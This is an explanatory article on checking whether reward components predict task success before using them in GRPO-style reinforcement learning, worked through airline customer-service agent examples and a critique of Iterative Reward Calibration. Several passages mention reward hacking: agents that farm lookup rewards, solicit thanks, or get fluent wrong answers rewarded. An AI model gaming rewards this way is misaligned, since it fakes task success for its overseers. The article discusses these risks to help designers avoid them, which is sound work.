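# Checking whether each reward component predicts task success before using it in reinforcement learning

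## Reward components, success labels and group-normalised training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. For a language model doing a multi-step task, the simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Designers often add smaller rewards for intermediate events, such as a correct tool call or a satisfied item on a marking scheme. Some of these speed up learning, but others leave the model worse at the task than it was before training. Designers can guard against this with little effort by computing each added reward on recorded attempts and checking whether its values differ between successes and failures.

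### An airline agent

When an airline customer writes in to cancel a booking, a language model can act as the customer-service agent, replying and calling one tool to look up the reservation and another to cancel it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of tasks like this for testing agents. Its airline part has 2,000 reservations and 300 flights. The agent has six tools that write to the database and seven that do not, and a second language model plays the customer.

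The language model in training is the *policy*: given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. Because the policy samples from those probabilities, four attempts at the same cancellation can go four different ways. One complete recorded attempt is a *rollout*. At the end of a rollout a program, the *verifier*, compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced, and its yes-or-no verdict is the *success label*. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, who trained agents on these airline tasks, define success in just this way. (The original benchmark also requires the agent's messages to contain any figures the customer needed.)

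The label is good but imperfect, because an agent might break the rules by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, and the database would still match. Yao and colleagues give this example and say that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. Any test that compares a component with the success label inherits this error.

### Sparse and dense rewards

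A reward that depends only on the final outcome is *sparse*. A *dense* reward also scores partial progress or single steps. The usual way to build one is to compute several *reward components* separately and add them up with weights:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

For the airline agent, $r_1$ could be the success label, with weight 1, and $r_2$ could equal 1 if the agent looked up the customer's booking, with weight 0.3. Modecrua and colleagues initially used a similar value, a reward of 0.3 for turns in which the agent only read from the database.

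One reason to include the second term is that the success label can't distinguish between attempts when they all fail. If the agent fails every cancellation, all its rollouts score 0. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this situation with a puzzle in which a model must find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced a correct path, so the outcome reward alone gave it nothing to learn from.

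The label also does not show which step mattered. An agent may look up the right booking and then cancel the wrong one, and both steps get the same 0. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a solution can set the problem up correctly but contain an error in the last step, and outcome-only training then penalises the correct steps along with the wrong one.

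Dense rewards can make a large difference. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. Its success rate was 4% before training. It reached 4.2% when they rewarded only passing the whole test suite, and 22% when the reward was proportional to the share of tests passed. But denser rewards are not always better. In a text adventure game, a model trained with the PPO algorithm started at 29% and reached 41% with a sparse reward. It stayed at 29% with a moderately dense reward and reached 58% with the densest one. With another algorithm, RLOO, both dense rewards reached 55% and the sparse one 35%, so whether the moderately dense reward helped depended on the training algorithm.

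The star-graph results are more discouraging. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two methods with step-level rewards and one that encourages varied answers, and none of them solved the ten-branch puzzle. Part of the explanation is how those step rewards work: they measure how much a step changes the chance of eventual success, and if no continuation ever succeeds, the change is zero everywhere. A fixed payment for a lookup would not have that particular problem. However, the researchers also borrowed stronger models to estimate the chance of success, which gave 50 to 60% of steps a non-zero score, and training still failed, often with the model repeating characters until it ran out of room. What worked was leaving the reward alone and mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. (Two other kinds of easier graph did not help.)

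### Four rollouts, worked by hand

Training does not use the total reward directly. It first converts the reward into an *advantage*, a signed number that sets how strongly training reinforces or suppresses what the agent did. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets this number by comparing rollouts of the same task. The policy attempts the task several times, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

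$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover that group of rollouts only. This rescaling is *group normalisation*. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Modecrua and colleagues use four rollouts per task. Suppose the airline agent handles one cancellation four times, looks up the booking every time, and gets the cancellation right once:

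| Rollout | What the agent did after the lookup | Success (weight 1) | Lookup (weight 0.3) | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancelled the right booking | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Cancelled a different booking | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Transferred the customer to a person | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Ended the chat without cancelling | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.55. Rollout 1 is 0.75 above the mean and the other three are each 0.25 below it. The squared distances add up to 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of rollouts) gives 0.25, whose square root is the standard deviation, 0.5. Dividing each rollout's distance from the mean by 0.5 gives +1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure.

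Without the lookup component, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean drops by 0.3, to 0.25. Each reward's distance from the mean is unchanged, so the advantages are again +1.5 and −0.5. The lookup component would have no effect at any weight, because the policy learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a reward with the same value across the group also contributes nothing in methods that normalise each component separately before adding them.

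Outcome-only GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so in the table the lookup in rollout 1 gets +1.5 and the equally good lookups in the other three rollouts get −0.5 each. These advantages sum to zero, so training makes the policy roughly no more or less likely to look up bookings, even though cancelling the right booking requires the lookup.

If rollout 4 skips the lookup and guesses, its reward falls to 0 and the advantages become about +1.45, −0.31, −0.31 and −0.84. The component now has an effect, because training suppresses the failures that included a lookup less than the one that did not, as the designer intended.

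If rollout 1 also fails, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The advantages are then +0.5 for the first three rollouts and −1.5 for the last, so training reinforces three failed conversations. Lowering the component's weight from 0.3 to 0.03 barely changes the advantages, because each reward's deviation from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold. When every rollout in a group fails, reducing a component's weight therefore gives almost no protection, and only setting it to zero removes the effect.

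Even in mixed groups, a component's weight only loosely controls its influence on training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that under GRPO a component's influence on the advantage depends on how much the component varies. For two unrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the paper's formula gives correlations with the advantage of about 0.2 and 0.98. The paper also describes translation models trained on two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readable Japanese. GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy, and one model stopped using Japanese characters entirely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

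Both research groups propose normalising each component separately before adding them together. This evens out the scales but, as Olaleye and colleagues point out, it also gives a component a larger effective weight on tasks where it varies little. The effect can matter a good deal with continuous scores, but it hardly matters with yes-or-no components and four rollouts, where any nonzero standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58.

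### Predicting success, causing it, and being worth rewarding

A designer has to decide which reward components should have any weight, and intuition is unreliable. Modecrua and colleagues found that step rewards that looked reasonable left their agent worse than the untrained model. The correlation between a component and the success label in recorded rollouts is easy to compute and gives firmer evidence. It is harder to tell whether a component that predicts success in those rollouts will also improve the policy once training rewards it.

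A component predicts success if its value tends to differ between the successful and failed rollouts in some collection. This describes only the recorded rollouts, so rewarding the component may not increase success. For example, if customers say thank you more often after a successful cancellation, thanks would predict success, perhaps very well, but an agent rewarded for receiving thanks might just learn to solicit them. The tasks themselves can also create a correlation. If easy requests take fewer turns, short conversations will be correlated with success across the whole log, even if short attempts at any given request do no better than long ones. GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so the correlation across the log would be a misleading guide to what training will act on.

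Causing success is a stronger property than predicting it. A step causes success if taking it raises the chance of success from the same starting point. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show the difference with two half-finished solutions to a problem. One is in a promising state, and the next step lowers its chance of success by 0.05. The other is in a worse state, and the next step raises its chance by 0.20. The first solution is still more likely to succeed afterwards, so a score based on the chance of success after the step ranks the harmful step above the helpful one. They therefore reward the change in the chance of success, and estimate it with a different policy from the one in training. The choice of that policy matters. A very capable one will succeed whether or not the model has just restated the question, so scoring steps by its chance of success rewards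 restating the question.

A step can also cause success without predicting it. The lookup in the table is an example, since it appears in the failed rollouts as well as the successful one. A step that the policy never takes can't predict success either, even if the policy needs that step to succeed.

Deciding that a component is worth rewarding means predicting that a policy trained with it will succeed more often than one trained without it. Even if the component helps cause success, rewarding it may not have that effect. For example, an agent rewarded for every lookup may learn to look up booking after booking instead of cancelling anything, which is a form of reward hacking. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar danger in mathematics, where a model that scores reasoning steps can reward fluent solutions with wrong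 answers. Its remedy is to use the step scores only as relative signals, within limits set by the outcome.

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) proposes two formal requirements for a new reward. Any policy that maximises the new reward should also maximise the outcome reward, and the new reward should give feedback at each step that guides the policy towards success. A one-off reward of 0.3 for the lookup seems to meet the first requirement, because a policy can get the full 1.3 only by looking up the booking and cancelling it correctly. It fails the second in the group from the table, where it gave no guidance.

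A reward model, which is a trained model that scores outputs, can put every pair of outputs in the right order and still make training extremely slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen when the model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. A much less accurate model that spreads its scores more widely can get better results sooner. The paper also proves that a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another, because the two policies produce different outputs. A reward can likewise stop being useful to a single policy as training changes what it produces. Early on, when the airline agent sometimes forgets to look up the booking, a reward for the lookup may help. Once the agent always does the lookup, every attempt earns the same reward for it, and a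 correlation from the early rollouts no longer describes anything that training can use.

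## Measuring how well a component separates success from failure

A component has more *discriminative power* the further apart its values are in successful and failed rollouts. A common measure is the point-biserial correlation, which examiners have long used to find bad exam questions. It takes one line of code to compute, but it can mislead in several ways.

### The point-biserial correlation and phi

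The *point-biserial correlation* is the ordinary Pearson correlation between a numerical variable and a yes-or-no variable. For a reward component and a success label coded as 1 or 0, it simplifies to

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $M_1$ is the component's mean in the successes, $M_0$ its mean in the failures, $s$ its standard deviation over all the rollouts (dividing by their number, not by one less), and $p$ the success rate. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that the component tends to be higher in successes.

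Many components are themselves yes-or-no, such as whether the agent looked up the booking. $M_1$ and $M_0$ are then the shares of successes and failures that contain the event, and the correlation goes by the name *phi*. It can also come straight from four counts:

$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of successes and failures with the component, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers without it. Modecrua and colleagues call their measure a point-biserial correlation, but it is phi, because they correlate two binary variables: whether a type of turn is present and whether the task succeeds.

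As an example, take 100 rollouts of the airline agent, 60 of them successful:

| Component | In 60 successes | In 40 failures | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cancellation | 54 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Booking lookup | 60 | 39 | 0.12 |

(Six successes contain no cancellation because the airline's rules forbade one. In eight failures the agent cancelled correctly but got something else wrong.)

The cancellation appears in 90% of successes and 20% of failures. It appears in 62 of the 100 rollouts, so its standard deviation is √(0.62 × 0.38) = 0.485, and phi is 0.70 / 0.485 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.71. The lookup appears in 100% of successes and 97.5% of failures. Its standard deviation is only 0.0995, and phi is 0.12.

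The lookup's phi of 0.12 is less informative than it seems, because only one rollout lacks a lookup. That rollout failed, and if it had succeeded, phi would have been −0.08. With 99 rollouts containing the lookup and 60 succeeding, 0.12 is also the highest value phi could have taken. A low phi can therefore mean that a component has little to do with success, or just that it hardly varied. This is one reason a step required for success can correlate only weakly with it.

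It also helps to compare the raw rates, both how often the component occurs in successes and failures and how often rollouts succeed with and without it. The cancellation is 70 percentage points more common in successes than in failures, and rollouts with a cancellation succeed 71 points more often than rollouts without one (87% against 16%). For the lookup, the same two differences are 2.5 points and 61 points, but the 61 points come entirely from the one rollout without a lookup. Phi is the geometric mean of the two differences, so it doesn't show how far apart they are.

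### The correlation changes with the success rate

Suppose a graded component scores each conversation from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.8 in successes, a mean of 0.5 in failures, and an overall standard deviation of 0.3. If 60% of the conversations succeed, the correlation $r$ between score and success is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.3 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49.

Now let the success rate rise to 95% while the scores within each class keep the same mean and spread. The overall variance has a part from the spread within the classes, $s_w^2$, and a part from the gap between them:

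$$s^2 = s_w^2 + p(1-p)(M_1 - M_0)^2$$

At 60% success, $s_w^2$ is 0.09 − 0.24 × 0.09 = 0.0684. At 95%, the overall variance becomes 0.0684 + 0.0475 × 0.09 = 0.0727, the standard deviation is about 0.27, and $r$ drops to 0.24. The correlation has halved, although the component separates successes from failures as well as before. Because the formula is symmetrical, $r$ would also be 0.24 at a 5% success rate. If a policy improved from 5% to 50% success and then to 95%, $r$ would roughly double and then fall back to 0.24, making the component seem to get better and then worse.

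Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two means divided by the spread within the classes, does not have this problem. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d*, gives the conversion:

$$d = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a $d$ of 0.52 when the classes are equal in size, but 1.18 when one class holds 95% of the cases, so a fixed cut-off on $r$ becomes stricter as the success rate moves away from 50%. McGrath and Meyer, in *When effect sizes disagree*, warn that this sensitivity to class balance can change the conclusions people draw from the same data.

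Even a perfect ordering, with every success scoring above every failure, need not give a correlation of 1. If the scores are spread evenly over their range, the most that $r$ can reach is √(3p(1−p)), which is 0.87 at 50% success and 0.38 at 95%. Stenner (1995), in *Point-biserial fit indices*, gives the same 0.87 for exam questions that half the candidates answer correctly. (Stenner's figure for questions with a 95% pass rate is 0.71, which does not fit the formula.)

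The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is often a better choice when success rates differ. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher component value than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(X_1 > X_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X_1 = X_0)$$

$X_1$ and $X_0$ are the component's values in the success and the failure. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Each comparison pairs one success with one failure, so the AUC doesn't depend on how common successes are. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* makes the same point about the curve in general, whose random baseline is an AUC of 0.5 at any class balance. If the graded scores above have roughly bell-shaped distributions, their AUC is 0.79 at both success rates. For a yes-or-no component,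 the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between its "yes" rates in successes and failures, so the cancellation has an AUC of 0.85 and the lookup has 0.51.

Leaving out ties can be badly misleading. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a success and a failure. The lookup gives the two different values in only 60 of these pairs, but the success gets the higher value in all 60, so the lookup would get a perfect score if ties were left out.

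Even a stable AUC can be imprecise when failures are rare. In this example, 100 rollouts at 95% success include only five failures, and the standard error of the AUC is about 0.10, compared with 0.045 at 60% success. The correlation is fine for ranking graded components on a single batch of rollouts, since $p$ is the same for every component. The AUC is safer for comparing batches from different stages of training.

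### Components that never vary

If every rollout contains a lookup, both means are 1, the standard deviation is 0, and the formula gives 0/0. The correlation is undefined, as it also is when every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. Statistical software usually returns "not a number". If a script replaces this with zero, the component will appear unrelated to success, although the rollouts contain no evidence either way. The AUC can mislead in a similar way, because a constant component ties in every pair and gets exactly 0.5, the same as a component that varies at random.

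In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model writes criteria, such as avoiding digressions, for marking its own reasoning on mathematics questions. A criterion counts towards the reward only if its scores vary across several attempts at the same question (a standard deviation above zero) and have a correlation above 0.2 with getting the correct answer.

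Models trained only on criteria that passed this filter got better at mathematics, while models trained on random scores did not, so the criteria carried a usable signal. The filter's own contribution is less clear because the comparison was with random scores, not with unfiltered criteria.

Dropping a constant component does no immediate harm under group normalisation, because a constant has no effect there. But a designer who wants to know whether the lookup matters needs some rollouts without a lookup, perhaps from an earlier version of the policy or from runs with the tool switched off.

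### Pooling different tasks

A correlation over a whole log mixes two questions: which attempts at a task succeed, and which tasks are easy. Consider a component that equals 1 when the agent uses its calculator, on an easy task (a plain cancellation) and a hard one (a rebooking with a price difference), with 100 rollouts of each:

| Rollouts | Success with calculator | Success without | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
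| Easy task | 19 of 20 (95%) | 71 of 80 (89%) | 0.08 |
| Hard task | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.13 |
| Both together | 37 of 100 (37%) | 73 of 100 (73%) | −0.36 |

On each task, the agent succeeds more often when it uses the calculator, but in the pooled data, calculator use is associated with much less success. This happens because the agent mostly uses the calculator on the hard task, where it usually fails with or without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

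The covariance, which is the top half of the correlation before any rescaling, splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Cov}(X,Y \mid \text{task})]}_{\text{within tasks}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}(E[X \mid \text{task}],\, E[Y \mid \text{task}])}_{\text{between tasks}}$$

$X$ is the component and $Y$ is the success label. In the calculator example, the within-task part is +0.015 and the between-task part is −0.105, for a total of −0.09.

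Group-normalised training acts only on the within-task part, because it compares each rollout only with others of the same task. A designer who saw −0.36 and penalised calculator use would be training the agent to avoid something associated with success on both tasks.

The designer computes the within-task correlation by subtracting each task's mean from both the component and the success label, then correlating the remainders. In the example this gives 0.11. The designer should exclude tasks on which every rollout had the same outcome, because they contain no information about the association and only add to the component's variance. The designer can also compute a within-task AUC by comparing successes only with failures on the same task.

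Pooling can also exaggerate a real association. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts and compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all the answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variance in scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference) came from differences between prompts. When the judge picked the best of the four answers, its picks improved on random choice by only 21% as much as perfect picks would have. Landesberg did not train a model on these scores, but picking the best answer to a prompt depends on score differences within that prompt, as GRPO does.

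### Sampling error and repeated rollouts

For a component unrelated to success, the standard error of the correlation is about 1/√N, where N is the number of independent rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.1, so correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 are consistent with no relationship.

The formula often gives too small a standard error. Olaleye and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate can be several times larger for skewed yes-or-no rewards, and that similarity among the rollouts of a task can reduce the effective sample size by a factor of up to the number of rollouts per task. If the 100 rollouts are four attempts at each of 25 tasks, they may provide only as much information as 25 independent rollouts. The standard error would then be 0.2, and an unrelated component could easily show a correlation of 0.3.

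A bootstrap over tasks accounts for this. The designer draws 25 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all four rollouts of each task drawn, and recomputes the correlation. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Landesberg resampled whole prompts in this way and, with 5,000 prompts, got an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the within-prompt correlation. With 50 prompts, the interval would be about ten times as wide and would include zero.

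Estimates from a single task are even noisier. On one question with sixteen attempts, a criterion unrelated to correctness would pass a cut-off of 0.2 by chance about a quarter of the time. For most audits, it makes more sense to combine the within-task deviations from many tasks than to judge a component task by task.

Testing many components at once adds another source of false positives. If a designer tests 20 unrelated components at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The designer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20, which raises the correlation needed for significance with 100 independent rollouts from about 0.2 to about 0.3. Another option is to choose components on half of the tasks and check them on the other half. This also gives a fairer estimate of their strength, since the highest of 20 correlations is probably partly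 due to luck.

### Overlapping components

Two components can each correlate with success even when one adds no information to the other. Suppose the airline agent sends a confirmation message after half of its correct cancellations and at no other time. The message then appears in 27 of the 60 successes and 4 of the 40 failures, which gives a phi of 0.37, and many designers would keep a component with that value. But among rollouts with a correct cancellation, 27 of 31 succeed with the message and 27 of 31 succeed without it, so the message doesn't help predict success once the designer knows whether the cancellation was correct.

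Logistic regression is the standard tool for this. It models the odds of success as a function of all the components together:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each coefficient measures how the log-odds of success change with one component while the others stay fixed. Here the coefficient of the message is exactly 0, and that of the cancellation is log 36, or about 3.6, so a correct cancellation multiplies the odds of success by 36. The designer can use conditional logistic regression to compare only rollouts of the same task. If the designer adds the lookup to an ordinary logistic regression, its best-fitting coefficient is infinite because no rollout without a lookup succeeded. The software then needs a penalty on large coefficients to return a finite estimate.

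A reward that ignores overlap between its components counts the same thing several times. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about longer opening hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Several methods adjust the weights automatically. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives a criterion more weight if it varies a lot between rollouts and less if it correlates with the other criteria. It then combines these weights with importance weights set in advance, because variation does not show that a criterion matters. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) derives weights from the covariance between criteria.

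Automatically removing the correlation between two reward components can turn one of them into a penalty when they are nearly identical. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that does this before adding the rewards up. They prove that, with weights of 1 and 0.3, the method gives the lighter reward a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In their mathematics runs, the accuracy and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, and their effective weights became 2.94 and −2.01. The method therefore penalised correct formatting, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

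Logistic regression coefficients can turn negative in the same way, so copying them into the reward is risky. It is safer to use the regression to find duplicate components, then merge them or drop all but one.

### Choosing a measure

Kendall's tau-b is useful when the outcome is a ranking or a grade instead of a yes-or-no label. It looks at every pair of rollouts and counts the pairs that the component and the outcome put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

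$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{n_X\, n_Y}}$$

where $n_X$ is the number of pairs that do not tie on the component and $n_Y$ the number that do not tie on the outcome. Because it uses only the order, a few extreme scores cannot dominate it. With a yes-or-no label, though, it has little advantage. If the component is yes-or-no as well, tau-b equals phi. If the component is graded, tau-b depends on the success rate much as $r$ does. For the graded component with an AUC of 0.79, it falls from about 0.40 at 60% success to 0.18 at 95%.

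| Measure | Cancellation | Lookup | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-biserial or phi | 0.71 | 0.12 | Screening components on the same rollouts |
| Difference in rates (successes minus failures) | 70 points | 2.5 points | Yes-or-no components, especially when explaining results to others |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.51 | Graded components, or comparisons between different success rates |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.71 | 0.12 | Outcomes with several grades, or rankings |
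| Odds ratio from logistic regression | 36 | No finite value | Components that overlap |

For yes-or-no components, the difference in rates is probably the best default. It is easy to interpret and does not depend on the success rate, and the AUC would add no information.

### How examiners use the same statistic

The point-biserial correlation comes from educational testing, where examiners correlate whether each student answered a question correctly with the student's total score. Stenner reports that Richardson and Stalnaker derived it in 1933 from a coefficient Karl Pearson had published in 1909. A reward audit uses the same calculation, with task success in place of a correct answer and the component's value in place of the total score.

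When examiners correlate scores on a question with total exam scores, they usually leave that question out of the total, because otherwise it correlates partly with itself. Reward components can have the same problem. If the verifier already checks that the right booking is cancelled, a component based on that check will correlate with success because the check is part of how success is defined.

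A negative correlation means that weaker students did better on a test question than stronger ones, usually because the answer key is wrong. The University of Texas at Austin's *Interpreting Test Results* advises examiners to remove questions with correlations near or below zero. For a reward component, a bug is likewise the first thing to suspect, perhaps in the code that compares the agent's tool calls with the correct ones.

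Examiners also have cut-offs, but these do not carry over well to reward components. The Texas guidance calls 0.40 or higher very good and 0.30 to 0.39 good. The University of Minnesota's *ITEM ANALYSIS REPORT* cites a minimum of 0.29 for a class of about 50 and 0.20 for a class of about 100. These minimums are close to two standard errors at each class size, so they mostly reflect sampling error and would fall further with thousands of rollouts. Conventions also differ between fields. Metsämuuronen notes that a correlation of 0.24 counts as low for an exam question but medium by Cohen's widely used standards.

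A simpler statistic from the same field is the discrimination index, the exam equivalent of the difference in rates. It is the share of high scorers who answered a question correctly minus the share of low scorers who did, where the two groups are often the top and bottom 27% of students. *Item Discrimination Indices*, a reference note on these statistics, adds that a question can discriminate so strongly that it only repeats information from the rest of the test.

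Researchers now apply these methods to the questions in AI benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that, under a simple model from item response theory (which explains answers by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question), no question should correlate negatively with the total score, so a negative correlation is a reason to inspect the question. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) cautions that benchmarks often fit the assumptions behind such statistics poorly, since they mix different types of question and their grading errors may follow a pattern. Rollout logs have the same problems. In addition, the policy will change in response to whatever the designer rewards, a problem that exams mostly avoid.

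### A checklist for an audit

1. Collect rollouts from the current policy with the same sampling settings as in training, several per task, and read some of them to check the success labels.
2. For each component, count how many successes and failures have each value. If it never or hardly ever varies, record "no evidence", not zero.
3. Subtract the task means, leave out tasks with only one outcome, and compute the correlation. If the pooled figure is very different, the component is partly a measure of how hard the task is.
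4. Add the difference in rates for yes-or-no components and the AUC for graded ones, especially when comparing different stages of training.
5. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.
6. If there are many components, confirm the promising ones on tasks that played no part in choosing them.
7. Look for a bug behind every clearly negative correlation before reversing the component's sign.
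8. Fit a logistic regression with all the remaining components, and merge or drop those that add nothing.

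## Iterative Reward Calibration on airline tasks: the procedure

An audit measures how well each reward component separates successes from failures. While training their airline agent, Modecrua and colleagues developed a rule, Iterative Reward Calibration, for turning these measurements into rewards. Each kind of action gets a reward proportional to its correlation with success. After more training, the designer measures the correlations again and resets the rewards. The first round is good at exposing useless rewards. Later rounds are riskier because a step that the agent has learned to do reliably loses most of its correlation with success.

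### The procedure step by step

The method gives rewards to *turns*, where a turn is one message or tool call by the agent. It sorts them into seven tiers:

| Tier | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Made a call from the task's list of correct (reference) actions |
| Partial match | Called the right tool with only some of the right arguments |
| Read-only | Made some other lookup, search or calculation |
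| State-changing | Made some other booking, cancellation, change or transfer |
| Error | Made a call that failed |
| Duplicate | Repeated an earlier call |
| Message | Wrote to the customer |

One round then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy on the training tasks and record the rollouts with their success labels.
2. Assign every turn to a tier.
3. For each tier, mark a rollout 1 if it contains a turn of that tier and 0 if it doesn't, and correlate the marks with success.
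4. Set the tier's reward $r_k$ from its correlation $\varphi_k$:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\varphi_k & \text{if } |\varphi_k| \geq \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

5. Compute the advantages as the training code would, and check that each tier's advantage has the same sign as its correlation.
6. Train with the new rewards and go back to step 1.

Here $\alpha$ scales the rewards, and $\theta$ is the threshold below which a correlation is treated as zero. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\theta$ = 0.15, the correct cancellation from the earlier example (phi 0.71) would get a reward of 0.71, and the booking lookup (phi 0.12) would get 0.

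Steps 3 and 4 use different units. The correlation is based on whether a tier appears in a rollout at all, but the agent receives the reward on every turn in that tier. If read-only turns had a positive reward, an agent that looked up five different bookings would receive it five times. The duplicate tier wouldn't prevent this because it only covers repeats of the same call.

The tiers are also rather coarse. Modecrua and colleagues put transferring the customer to a person in the state-changing tier, alongside bookings and cancellations, although a transfer doesn't change the booking. A penalty on that tier therefore discourages both wrong cancellations and unnecessary transfers, which may correlate quite differently with success.

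### Matching calls to the reference actions

The first two tiers depend on code that recognises a reference action, and Modecrua and colleagues had to fix how theirs compared arguments. Under their matching rule, a call is an exact match if it uses the right tool and all its arguments equal the reference arguments, including the contents of nested ones such as a list of flights. An exact match scores 1. A call to the right tool with at least one correct argument scores

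$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{number of correct arguments}}{\text{number of reference arguments}}$$

Errors in this code can distort the audit of two tiers. If the code fails to recognise a correct cancellation, it puts the call in the state-changing tier instead of the exact-match tier. The exact-match tier then looks less useful than it is, because some successes seem to lack a match, and the state-changing tier looks less harmful than it is, because some of its calls were correct.

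The partial score is generous. A flight-change call with four arguments scores 0.875 if the agent gets only the payment method wrong. The verifier would still fail the rollout, because the database would record the wrong payment. A cancellation has only one argument, the reservation number, so cancelling the wrong booking earns nothing. The credit for a mistake therefore depends partly on how many arguments the tool takes.

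### The audit of 5,952 rollouts

Modecrua and colleagues applied the audit to 5,952 rollouts, of which about 56% succeeded. For each tier, they reported the percentage for successes minus the percentage for failures. This gap was +67.1 points for exact matches, +8.4 for partial matches and +0.1 for read-only turns. The two negative gaps in the table were −1.6 and −76.0.

They then lowered the reward for each read-only turn from 0.3 to 0, and the reward for each state-changing turn that matched no reference action from 0.1 to −0.1. An agent could collect the old rewards in a conversation that was going wrong, although both had seemed sensible because an agent has to look things up and eventually has to act.

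The direction of these changes is easy to defend, but the table supports the details less well, partly because it reports gaps while the rule uses correlations. If a gap is a difference in how often a tier appears, the correlation also depends on how common the tier is. At a 56% success rate, a gap of 8.4 points gives a phi of 0.08 if the tier appears in half of the rollouts and 0.14 if it appears in a tenth of them. With a threshold of 0.1, the tier could earn a reward in the second case but not in the first.

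The rows also don't seem to share a denominator. The read-only row is split about 50/50 between successes and failures. This probably means that half of all read-only turns came from successful rollouts and half from failed ones. It is unlikely to mean that half of the successful conversations contained a lookup, since almost all airline requests need one. If so, a tier unrelated to success would be split 56/44, a gap of +12, because 56% of rollouts succeeded. The even split would then mean that failed rollouts averaged about 27% more read-only turns than successful ones, perhaps because conversations that go wrong tend to run longer.

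This matters more for partial matches. If their percentages were calculated the same way, the gap of +8.4 is also below the neutral +12, so partial matches were slightly more common in failed rollouts and the designer would be rewarding a weak sign of failure. If +8.4 is instead the difference in the share of rollouts that contain a partial match, it is a weak sign of success. Anyone repeating the audit should record both the share of rollouts that contain each tier and the average number of turns per rollout.

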